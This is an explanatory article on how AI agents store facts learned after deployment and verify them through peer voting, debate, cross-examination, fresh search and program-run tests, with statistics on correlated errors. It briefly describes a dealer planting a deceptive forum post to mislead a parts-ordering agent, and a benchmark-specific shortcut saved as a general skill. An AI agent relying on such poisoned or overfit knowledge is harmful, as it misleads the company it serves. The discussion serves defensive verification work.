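# Checking what an AI agent has learned with other agents and human experts before relying on it

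## What it means for an agent to learn a fact and rely on it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and stored notes. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. The model reads the task and the results so far, then chooses the next step. A learned fact is any statement, rule or procedure that an agent picks up after deployment, even if it is false. For example, the agent may read a statement on a web page, infer a rule from a run of successes, or receive a procedure from another agent.

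An agent relies on a learned fact when it acts on the fact, draws further conclusions from it or passes it on as true. Learning a fact is separate from relying on it, because the agent can store the fact without using it, or ask somebody about it before using it.

An agent that orders spare parts for a fleet of trucks might need part A for one truck, but the manufacturer has discontinued it. The agent searches the web and finds a forum post whose writer reports that part B can replace part A. The post looks sensible, and the agent has no experience with B. Ordering B will put the truck back on the road within days if the writer is right. Otherwise, the company will have paid for a part that does not fit or that fails on the highway.

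### Where the agent keeps what it learns

At first the forum post is only in the agent's context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) treats this window as the agent's working memory. The window has limited room, and the agent starts the next session without the post unless it has been saved elsewhere.

One place to store a learned fact is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. To put "B replaces A" there, developers have to train the model further, and they can't easily delete that one fact afterwards. Further training can also damage what the model knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reviews work that found an external memory store can take in new information without this damage, which is a good reason to keep daily findings outside the weights.

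Researchers often divide the memory an agent keeps outside its model's weights into working memory, episodic memory for past experiences, semantic memory for facts and procedural memory for skills. Sumers and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2023, and *Procedural Graphs* (2026) adopts it. In practice, episodic memory is a collection of notes. Generative Agents, a simulated world that Park and colleagues built in 2023, stored every observation with a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that lets software find notes of similar meaning. The ordering agent's note might contain the date, the forum's address and the sentence about part B.

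Semantic memory stores the claim without the circumstances. It can be a structured knowledge base, such as a knowledge graph, which is a network of things and the relations between them. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* describes a system called HippoRAG, in which a language model turns passages of text into a knowledge graph and a separate module searches it. In the truck company's graph, a link labeled "replaces" would now lead from "part B" to "part A".

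A library of procedures holds instructions for acting, which may be scripts, routines that a computer can run, or workflows in plain English. The entry here would be something like "when a mechanic requests part A, order part B."

A fact can pass through all of these stores. Surveys that *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) draws on describe agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. On Monday the agent writes its note. Some weeks later a second truck needs part A, a search of the notes returns the sentence to the context window, and the model reads it alongside the day's instructions. In between, the agent or its software may have merged old notes into general statements. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this merging step fragile and hard to validate because it usually depends on a developer's hand-written rules or a language model's periodic summaries. A summary can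 easily keep "B replaces A" but omit that the claim came from one person on a forum.

The loss is greater with procedures. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that they leave out the evidence that justified them. An agent that runs the ordering script in June sees an instruction and has no reason to suspect that it is based on a rumor. The missing information is the fact's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on.

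### How a new fact can be wrong

In the simplest case, the source is wrong because the writer of the post mistakenly believed that B fits. The agent can also misread a correct source, for example by filing a post's claim about part A2 under A.

An agent can turn a true rule into a false one by applying it too broadly. Suppose B replaces A on trucks built after 2019, but the agent records the replacement for the whole fleet. The same error can occur with procedures. *Learning to Remember* describes a workflow that succeeded only because of a shortcut specific to one benchmark test, but was then stored in the library as a general skill. Repeated success on near-identical tasks does not reveal this problem, so the survey recommends testing whether a procedure also works on different tasks.

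Other facts go out of date. B could replace A when the agent made its note, but the manufacturer has since moved the bolt holes. The same survey notes that a policy for using a tool can become unsafe when the environment changes, and calls for ways to retire stored procedures and roll them back to earlier versions.

Last, somebody may plant the falsehood. For example, a dealer with a large stock of unsold Bs might write the post himself. Unlike someone making an honest mistake, he can design the post to pass the checks he expects, by including a part number and a photograph and having two friends reply that it worked for them.

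No single remedy fixes all of these errors. Rereading the post will expose a misreading, but it won't reveal that the post itself is false. Dating the note helps with stale facts but not with a misleading claim that a dealer posted yesterday.

The agent can respond to the post in three ways. It can use the fact at once and order B, which is the fastest option and works well if the post is true. It can cross-check the fact before relying on it, by asking peers (other AI agents) or experts (people who know the field) to judge it. Checking takes time, and a checker may accept a false claim or reject a true one. Or the agent can keep the fact as provisional knowledge, marked as unchecked and restricted in use. For example, it might ask the supplier about part B, while the company's software blocks any order based on the post alone. An agent can also combine these options, such as by keeping a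 fact provisional while an expert checks it.

### The 2002 symposium

Computer scientists were studying the problem well before agents ran on language models. In March 2002, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) devoted one of its nine spring symposia in Palo Alto, California, to safe learning agents. The ten papers listed in the symposium volume, *Safe Learning Agents*, range from control theory to the "social pathologies" of adaptive agents.

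One contribution counted an agent as safe if people can trust their own understanding of it and predict what it will do. If the agent learns, users must therefore be able to foresee how learning will change its behavior. Most users expect learning to improve the agent and, in particular, expect it to still solve every problem it could solve before.

The sandbox protocol is an attempt to meet that expectation. In software, a sandbox is a closed space where a program can run without touching live systems. An agent that learns in one can try out new rules before they affect its real work. A parts agent, for example, would test new substitutions before any real order depended on them. This delay makes the sandbox unsuitable for some agents, which have to apply what they learn almost immediately. For them, the paper described an incremental protocol, under which the agent learns while it works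 and new rules come into use as it acquires them. Under this protocol, a substitution the parts agent learned at ten o'clock can affect an order it places five minutes later.

The paper then reported an experiment with Blackbox, a planning program that had done well in competitions. A planner searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Blackbox had also gained a learning component, which produces rules to guide this search. Under the incremental protocol, it solved far fewer problems.

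That result seems odd given what learning had done for Blackbox in other conditions. In *Learning Declarative Control Rules for Constraint-Based Planning*, Huang, Selman and Kautz trained the planner in advance on ten or fewer small problems per domain. Blackbox solved each practice problem with a plan that used the fewest possible time steps. The learner then treated the actions in the plan as right and the possible actions that the plan left out as wrong. An algorithm based on FOIL built general rules from these examples, adding conditions to a rule one at a time until it no longer covered any counterexample. A typical rule from the package-delivery domain is that a package should not be unloaded from an airplane outside the package's destination city. After each further practice problem, the program discarded any rule that conflicted with the new plan.

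With the finished rules, one hard delivery problem took 291 seconds to solve, down from 3,522. Another, which Blackbox had failed to solve in two hours, took less than eleven seconds.

Huang and colleagues also warned that too small a training set could in principle produce rules that exclude every solution to some problem, because the learned rules are generalizations from examples and do not follow logically from the facts of the domain. This never happened in their tests. But a planner that uses its rules as soon as it learns them necessarily starts with a tiny training set, and this may well be what went wrong under the incremental protocol.

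Bad rules probably cause a second problem. Blackbox detects a bad rule by comparing it with the plans of solved problems, but once the rule is in use, it can keep the planner from finding the plan that would have refuted it. An ordering agent can get stuck in the same way. If it wrongly concludes that no supplier stocks part A any more, it stops asking suppliers, and nothing it sees afterwards will correct the mistake. The experiment covered one planner and one learning method, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about agents today, but this way of getting stuck does not depend on the details of Blackbox.

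Others at the symposium also worried about how an agent moves from old behavior to new. In *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, Miller, Massey and Gardner planned to run old and new versions of a driver-assistance agent side by side until the new one had earned trust. Another contributor complained that most research ignored how quickly an agent has to learn and act.

### Monkeys that do not learn

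Bryson and Hauser (2002), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, noticed that primates learn more than most animals but persistently fail at some tasks that seem well within their reach. They hypothesized that failing to learn in some settings may be an adaptation that protects the rest of the animal's behavior. They pictured an animal or agent that already copes well as living on an island surrounded by useless and dangerous ways of acting, and unlimited learning can carry it off the island.

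Most of the examples come from cotton-top tamarins, a small species of monkey. In one task, an experimenter puts food in a clear box with a single open side. Adult tamarins reach straight for the food and repeatedly hit the transparent wall. If they practice with an opaque box first, they learn to find the opening and can then manage the clear one. They are therefore capable of the skill, but the sight of the food seems to interfere with it. In another task, food goes down an opaque, S-shaped tube. When the tube stands upright, the tamarins expect the food to be directly below the point where it went in. They get it right when the same tube lies flat, but they cannot then apply this knowledge to the upright tube.

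Rhesus macaques that see fruit drop above a table, but cannot see where it lands, search for it under the table. If experimenters instead show them the outcome, the macaques look longer when the fruit is on the ground than when it is on the table, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. The animals therefore seem to know, at some level, where the fruit should be, but they do not rely on this knowledge when they search.

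It is harder to show that any of this protects the monkeys. The box task is decent evidence that they don't simply lack the ability, but a strong expectation that things fall straight down could also be just a bias that usually gives the right answer. Bryson and Hauser were proposing a research program, and they offered the protective role as a hypothesis to model. In the extended abstract that preceded the paper, they expected agents built on this principle to sometimes pass up useful behavior, as the monkeys do (Bryson and Hauser, 2001).

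Their argument about machines does not depend on the evidence from monkeys. Developers make an artificial agent reliable by extensively verifying its behavior, through formal proof or experiment. Verification can cover learned behavior only if they have also tested every new behavior the agent is likely to acquire, which is feasible only when the agent can learn a narrow range of things. Bryson and Hauser therefore favored agents made of modules that each learn one kind of thing. With this design, the parts agent could freely update prices and delivery times, which are easy to test for, but could not teach itself new substitutes for brake parts.

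### Why the question came back

Agents that run on language models are much less confined, since they can store nearly anything that fits in a sentence. Many write to memory while they work and read it back at the next task, which is close to the incremental protocol of 2002. *HyperSkill* (2026) compares existing memory systems and finds that most add entries unconditionally, while a few prune, merge or remove duplicates. *Demystifying Agent Skills* lists handling contradictions among the problems that surveys of the field still regard as persistent. An agent may therefore store both "B replaces A" and "B does not fit A", and act on whichever its search returns.

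Agents have also begun to exchange what they learn. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a move toward writing procedures as explicit skills that different agents and models can share. These skills are easier to check than changes in a model's weights because people can read them and track their versions, which they cannot do with weight changes. However, when agents share skills, one agent's mistake can turn up in the work of others that never saw the original source.

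In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research expect future agents to accumulate knowledge continuously, without retraining, and to take on work such as running experiments, reporting news and curating archives. People already depend on the testimony of others because no one can master every subject. They may come to depend on agents that in turn depend on other agents, and Marchal and colleagues fear that critical review by humans could decline as this happens. Their paper argues from likely developments and does not measure how often such chains go wrong. They propose remedies including agents whose claims others can test and technical systems that record provenance. With such a record, an agent at another depot that received "B replaces A" as a finished skill could still trace it to a single forum post.

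## Asking other agents

An agent can ask several other AI agents, or peers, to judge a learned fact. The peers can answer separately and vote, or debate the claim over several rounds. A single peer can question the agent that made the claim, search for new evidence, or write a test for a program to run. The simplest way to compare how much computation these checks use is to count model calls, each a single run of a model from prompt to answer.

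Learning agents were judging each other's conclusions before language models existed. *Learning in Distributed Systems and Multi-Agent Environments* (Brazdil, Gams and colleagues, 1991) describes several systems in which they did so. In Sian's system, an agent that became confident enough in a rule proposed it on a shared board. The other agents tested the rule against their own data, then confirmed it, disagreed, suggested a change or gave no opinion. The system combined these replies and their confidence values into a net score, and the group kept, modified or withdrew the rule.

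Brazdil and colleagues also compared consulting other agents on every problem with consulting them once in advance. Gams's system consulted several knowledge bases for every problem. Brazdil and Torgo's system tested the agents' rules once, kept the good ones in a single combined theory, and solved later problems using only that theory. The second method produces answers faster, but the combined theory may need revision whenever one of the agents learns something new. The parts agent can likewise ask its peers about part B before every order, or ask once and store the answer.

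### Separate answers and a vote

To hold a vote, the agent's software sends the same question to several peers without showing them each other's answers. It then extracts the final answer from each reply and picks the most common one. A vote among five peers takes five model calls. The peers can also be five runs of one model, because a model's output is partly random and its answer can differ between runs. Researchers call this version self-consistency.

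Voting requires answers that software can count, such as "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". For longer answers, the peers can vote on each other's proposals in a second step, which adds one call per peer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) uses a voting prompt that lists the proposed solutions by number and instructs each agent to reply only with the number of the best one.

A vote helps because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose each of five peers rejects 70% of false facts and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, a majority will reject about 84% of false facts and only about 1% of true ones. If the company instead required all five peers to approve each fact, the vote would reject 99.8% of false facts but also 41% of true ones. Real models share many of their errors, so the actual gains are smaller.

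Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a more general version for questions with several possible answers. With enough independent votes, the right answer will almost certainly win if it is more likely than any single wrong answer, even if fewer than half the peers choose it. But if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it.

A majority can also overrule the one peer that is right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) covers 1,754 logged debates on questions from six public benchmarks, among three agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The majority answer was correct in 74.3% of the debates, and the outvoted agent's answer was correct in another 10.0%. An agent that stores only the winning answer loses the objection, so it is worth recording both.

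### Debate

Du and colleagues introduced debate among language models in 2023. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe and use the procedure in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Every agent first answers alone. In each later round, each agent sees what the others wrote in the previous round and can keep or revise its answer. After the last round, the software takes a majority vote. Du and colleagues reported significant gains over a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

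Studies give agents different instructions. In the main experiments of *When Debate Helps* (2026), each agent sees its own last response and shortened versions of the others', and is instructed to verify those answers before giving a new one. A separate judge is used only if the final vote is tied.

Debate with K agents and T rounds, counting the first, takes K × T calls. The calls also get longer, because agents have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out how many separate answers the same number of tokens would buy, where tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If agents read only the previous round, the number is

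KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the model's own reply as a share of all the tokens in one separate answer, prompt included. With three agents, three rounds, and replies as long as the prompt (r = ½), this comes to 9 + 6 = 15. The nine calls of the debate therefore cost as much as fifteen separate answers. The real cost can be higher. Ferreira and colleagues measured debates of this size and found that they used 3.4 times as many tokens as nine separate answers, and took 1.6 times as long.

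#### What debate adds to a vote

A debate also collects several answers and ends in a vote, so some of its gain over a single agent might come from the vote alone. Du and colleagues found that debate did better than a majority vote over several agents on their reasoning tasks. Choi and colleagues later separated the effect of voting from that of talking by counting the answers that five agents gave before they talked. They made this comparison on seven benchmarks, which included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They tested three forms of debate, which differed in who could read whose messages, for two, three and five rounds each.

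Ferreira and colleagues later ran more than 5,500 debates and controls with 23 open models. They gave debate and voting the same number of generated answers, so they compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine answers.

| Study | Single agent | Debate | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 73.8% (best version) | 76.9% |
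| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 69.9% (best version) | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models, four tasks | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

In all three comparisons, voting alone produced a slightly larger gain than debate. Debate won on some individual benchmarks, such as professional medicine with the Qwen model, where most versions of debate beat voting by one or two points. Voting had its biggest advantage in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote, 76% after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses, and 67% after three.

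Many published results that favor communicating agents depend on a weak baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of communicating agents beat a single answer. In 53 of these, the group's advantage disappeared when the baseline was a set of separate samples instead. Across the comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the communicating groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

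#### Why talking adds so little

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a weight for each possible answer, and the agent adds one to an answer's weight whenever a peer gives that answer. If an agent begins with a weight of 3 on "B fits" and 2 on "B does not fit", its belief that B fits is 60%. Five peers with the same belief will on average send three messages for and two against, so the expected weights become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. A particular debate can move the group toward the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays where it began, a property that makes the process a martingale.

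The experiments roughly fit this model, since the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. But the model assumes that a correct message is no more persuasive than a wrong one. When the researchers broke this symmetry by preventing any agent that had reached the correct answer from changing it, debate beat the vote by a wide margin, but doing this in practice requires already knowing the answer.

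According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a round of debate helps when more agents switch from a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The switches cancel out when 75% of the agents are right, because 30% of 25 and 10% of 75 are both 7.5. Debate would then improve a group that starts at 60% and harm one that starts at 90%. In the transcripts of Ferreira and colleagues, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one. Debate corrected mistakes in their tests, nearly all of them in the first exchange, but additional votes corrected at least as many.

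Reading other agents' messages also takes up room that an agent could use to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied agents that have to read and write within one fixed-size window. For example, if the window holds 4,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 400, and each peer's message takes 500, an agent has 2,600 tokens left for its own reasoning in a group of three, but 600 in a group of seven. Across five models, four reasoning tasks and 980 combinations of window and group size, voting matched or beat debate 93% of the time. The gap between them was widest in small windows and almost disappeared in large ones.

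Overfull context windows can also distort research on debate. Ferreira and colleagues at first found that debate scored 1.8 points lower than voting in one comparison. They then found that long transcripts had filled the context windows of five models, which returned blank final answers that were marked wrong. With larger windows, the two methods tied. Earlier studies that didn't check for blank answers may have underrated debate.

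#### Evidence in favor of debate

Voting does not always beat debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave both methods the same computing limit and found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses canceling out. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which the better method depended on the budget. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because each agent in Wunderlich's tests had its own context, so reading did not compete with reasoning in a shared one.

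Model size may also matter. In the legal reasoning tests in *L-MAD* (2026), models with 30 billion or more parameters generally did better when they negotiated a consensus, while models with around 8 billion did significantly better with a vote. One mistaken agent misled the smaller models more easily. Most of the evidence against debate comes from small models, so it is weaker for the much stronger models that companies use today. Still, Choi and colleagues found debate and voting about equal when they repeated two of their tests with a 32-billion-parameter model.

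The theory is also inconclusive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority vote. That proof assumes, among other conditions, that the agents' answers are independent given a hidden concept behind the question. Agents that have just read each other's arguments may not meet these conditions.

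A vote is the sensible default for a company because it costs less than a debate and is usually at least as accurate. If the peers disagree, one round of debate may be worth paying for, but more rounds seldom are.

All these benchmarks are limited as tests of checking learned facts, because they use questions that a model can answer from its training or by reasoning, whereas it may know nothing about an obscure truck part. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proved that if every agent sees the same evidence and none has other relevant information, discussion can't add information about the truth. Five peers who debate the forum post still have only that post as evidence, though discussion can help them make better use of it.

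The agents in Sian's system avoided this problem because each had its own data. Even then, agents have to share what they know and interpret it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate on a task called Hidden Profile, in which each agent gets only part of the evidence. Debate scored higher than pooling separate answers, which takes less compute, but lower than random guessing among the four options.

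### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, a second model questions the one that made the claim. Cohen and colleagues proposed this in *LM vs LM* (2023), inspired by courtroom questioning. They reasoned that a model that has made up a fact will probably contradict itself when asked about related matters. The second model can follow up on suspicious answers before it judges whether the claim is true. On four benchmarks, their method detected false claims better than the alternatives they tried.

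Each round of questions takes two calls, one for the examiner and one for the claimant, and the verdict takes another. The claimant needs access to its notes and the original source, or it has to answer from memory and may invent details.

An examination of the parts agent could start with its claim that B replaces A. The examiner asks where the claim comes from, which trucks it covers, and whether anyone has driven with the part. The agent reopens the post and answers that one person fitted B to a 2021 truck and reported no trouble after a week. The examiner then asks which truck the order is for and learns that it is for a truck from 2016. Finally, it asks what in the post shows that B fits trucks of that age, and the agent finds nothing. After three rounds and seven calls, the examiner rejects the claim for the whole fleet and keeps a narrower one, that B may replace A on trucks like the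 one in the post.

This check is good at finding misreadings and rules that an agent has applied too broadly, but much weaker when the source is false. Cohen and colleagues tested claims that models had made up themselves, and a model's answers about a claim it invented are often inconsistent. The parts agent, however, is repeating something it read. If a dealer with unsold Bs wrote the post and gave it a coherent story, the agent can answer every question consistently, and the check will miss the falsehood.

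### A fresh search

Exposing a false source usually takes outside evidence. In a fresh search, a peer agent looks for evidence that supports or contradicts the claim in sources other than the original. The peer needs a search tool and a record of where the claim came from. If the agent's memory contains "B replaces A" but not the address of the forum post it came from, the peer can find the same post and mistake it for independent confirmation.

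The peer can run this check next on the narrower claim about B. It adds the forum's address to a list of excluded pages, then writes three queries: one for the manufacturer's notices about discontinued parts, one for B's catalog entry, and one for repair reports. It opens six pages. One is a shop listing that repeats the post almost word for word, so the peer discards it as a copy. The catalog lists B for trucks built after 2019, and a repair manual shows that older trucks have different bolt holes. The peer records each finding with its source and whether it supports or contradicts the claim. It concludes that B fits the newer trucks but not the one from 2016. The search takes ten calls: three for the queries, six for the pages, and one for the verdict.

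*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check to build a set of test questions from recent news. One agent collected facts from the web, and a second searched again and labeled each recent fact credible, not credible or unclear. Only the credible ones stayed. People later examined 400 of the finished questions and found the supporting list of facts entirely correct for 94.2%. This is encouraging, but it covers only facts that passed the check and several other filters. It does not give a false rejection rate, or a catch rate, which would also require knowing how many false facts went in.

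#### Checking scientific claims

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested search-based checking on claims with known answers. They collected 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The databases record whether the field has accepted or rejected each claim. One claim is that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The agents could answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" did not count as agreement with the experts.

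Simple checks did poorly. On 406 of the biology claims, a model that read one relevant abstract chosen by experts agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time. When it read five abstracts from an ordinary search, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases the model called too many claims false because it treated a lack of support in a few abstracts as evidence against the claim. The parts agent could easily make the same mistake, since the web may have no second page about an obscure but good substitute. A peer that finds nothing should answer "unclear", so the agent can keep the fact provisional.

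The researchers' own system, ProClaim, builds a record as it searches. It extracts relevant facts from each paper, links them to their source, and marks whether they support or oppose the claim. The record sits in a file outside the model's context window, and each new search starts from what the record already contains. A small trained program scores whether the evidence is sufficient. Searching stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

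Ai and colleagues tested whether the record itself helped by giving one model the same retrieved papers in different forms, on a sample of 200 claims. Agreement was 65% with abstracts, 70% with full texts where available, and 77% with the extracted facts. Agents with the same search tools that let material pile up in their context reached only 60% to 63%. The stopping rule also mattered, since agreement dropped from 77% to 65% when the researchers told the agent to use all four rounds instead of following the trained program.

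So building up knowledge helps agents verify claims, at least if they organize it. ProClaim had a modest advantage over good general-purpose agents. On the full set, it agreed with the experts 73% of the time, against 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, two agents made mainly for programming. Its agreement also varied a lot by subject, from 80% on one set of protein interactions to 52% on nuclear states, where it answered "uncertain" for more than a third of the claims. A company should therefore not assume that a search that works well for one kind of fact will work for another.

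### A test that a program runs

All the checks so far rely on a model's judgment, which may change when the check is repeated. For some facts, a program can decide instead. Somebody first has to restate the claim as something a program can measure, such as "this script converts the supplier's price list without losing a row." An agent or a person then writes the test and runs it in a sandbox, and the agent stores the fact only if the test passes. Writing the test may take a few model calls, but running it takes none, so the company can repeat it every night.

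*Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that do technical work for scientists, and turns what an agent has learned into reusable tools and written instructions. Its general rule is that anything the model proposes is a prediction, to be stored only after a deterministic validator has confirmed it. Such a validator is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input. If it finds a fault, the agent must repair the stored tool and may not just work around the problem.

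Phronix's built-in validators check that a new tool compiles, loads properly, and does not duplicate an existing one. A new approach to a problem must measurably succeed on examples the agent did not use while developing it. People or agents can add tests for specific claims. If a test can't run because the machine lacks the necessary software, the result is "inconclusive" and does not count as a failure. This distinction is worth copying because otherwise a broken test would make the agent discard true facts.

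One learned fact was that a program for tracing data traffic needed an extra setting to install on a particular computer. An ordinary agent correctly identified the missing setting, but replaced the whole set of build tools instead of adding the setting. Phronix had stored the fix as a tool in an earlier run and installed the program without trouble. Phronix passed all 11 correctness checks on the complete job, while the ordinary agent passed six.

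Three models also attempted 30 software repair tasks. Without Phronix, they solved 29%, 27% and 65% of the tasks. With Phronix and an empty store, they solved 67%, 74% and 88%. With a store filled by earlier runs, they solved 91%, 87% and 89%. A task used about 0.4 million tokens with the filled store, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 million for one attempt without Phronix.

These figures overstate what the validator itself achieves. The filled store came from runs on the same 30 tasks, so the last condition mainly shows that the agent could reuse solutions it had already found. Phronix also allowed up to five attempts per task, while the solve rates without it come from single attempts. Devarajan and colleagues compared the complete system with an ordinary agent, so how much of the gain came from the validation rule is unknown. Compiling is also weak evidence that a tool does the right thing. The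 additional tests therefore matter a lot, but an agent that writes a test for its own claim can build the same misunderstanding into both.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

A program-run test can check work that is too long for people to review. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any group of referees could read in a reasonable time, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

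The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement really says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
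- The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel, the program at its core that accepts or rejects each step, approved the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. He used Claude Code to run the check, but programs determined the results. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and results.

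This differs from a vote because the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. It doesn't matter how reliable Claude is, or whether the models that helped with the checking share its blind spots. Doubt remains only about the checking programs and the meaning of the statement. Several independent checkers make a shared bug unlikely. The statement is short enough for people to read, and people wrote it well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody could have written it to suit Alpöge's proof.

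However, passing a test does not explain why a result is true, and mathematicians could rely on this one before they understood why it held. Rubinstein began a guide to the proof for human readers, but by November 22 his 265-page draft still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright.

#### Which facts a program can test

A program can settle a claim if people can state it exactly and the computer has all the information needed to check it. Proofs meet both conditions, as do many claims about software, such as whether a script runs or a file has the right format. But unlike a formal proof, which covers every case, a software test usually covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

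Most claims about the physical world can't be checked by computation. One of the false claims in the set used by Ai and colleagues is that niobium-86, a radioactive form of a metal, has a long-lived excited state with a half-life of about 56.3 seconds. The claim is exact, but a program can't show that it is false, because the evidence comes from experiments. A program also can't tell whether the writer of a forum post is honest.

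A program can partly test the claim that part B can replace part A by comparing their bolt holes, threads and load ratings in the manufacturer's catalog. If the bolt holes differ, the agent can reject the substitution without any model calls. If all the numbers match, the agent has learned only that the catalog describes two similar parts. The catalog may be wrong, or B may fail in heat that the catalog doesn't cover. Finding that out takes a test on a real truck or someone who has already fitted the part.

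## How much agreement between agents proves

When no program can verify a fact, an agent may have little evidence beyond its peers' agreement. If three peers accept "B replaces A", their agreement can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how accurate each peer is and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out his jury theorem, which gives two conditions under which a majority is more reliable than its members. Each judge must be right more often than not, and the judges' errors must be independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Kohli explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that under these conditions a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

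If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of nine 98.0%. But as Choi and colleagues' result implies, adding votes makes the majority less accurate when the judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Peers could usually be wrong about truck parts, for example if B looks so much like A that a model with no experience of either tends to assume it fits.

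Independence is harder to achieve than accuracy. If eight judges copy the ninth, the panel is exactly as reliable as that one judge.

### What three acceptances do to the odds

The theorem gives a panel's accuracy over many cases. A company also wants to know how likely a particular claim is to be true once other agents have accepted it.

Suppose a new claim has a 10% chance of being false, so the odds that it is true are 9 to 1. Three peers check it, and each accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Because a peer is four times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, each independent acceptance multiplies the odds by four.

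If all three accept the fact independently, the odds that it is true rise to 9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 576 to 1, so about one accepted fact in 577 is false. If two of them just repeat the third's answer, the agent still sees three acceptances, but only one counts, so the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 and about one accepted fact in 37 is false.

Even the figure of 36 to 1 holds only if one peer actually checked the claim. A peer that only repeated the forum post would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

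A peer's acceptance multiplies the odds that a fact is true by the share of true facts the peer accepts, divided by the share of false facts it accepts. A peer that accepts everything would be right about 90% of the facts in this example, but its acceptance would leave the odds unchanged. A peer's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much its acceptance should raise confidence in a fact.

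Most real peers fall somewhere between independence and echo. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and r is the correlation of their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate checkers always err together. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.2 and r is 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Both checkers therefore accept the same false claim 12% of the time, three times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

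### How many checkers a panel is worth

For a larger panel, researchers often estimate the effective number of checkers, the number of independent ones that would be worth as much:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of checkers and r the average correlation between their errors. Five checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

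The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n, but averaging can't remove error that the measurements share. The formula gives the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance as the average of the measurements with shared error.

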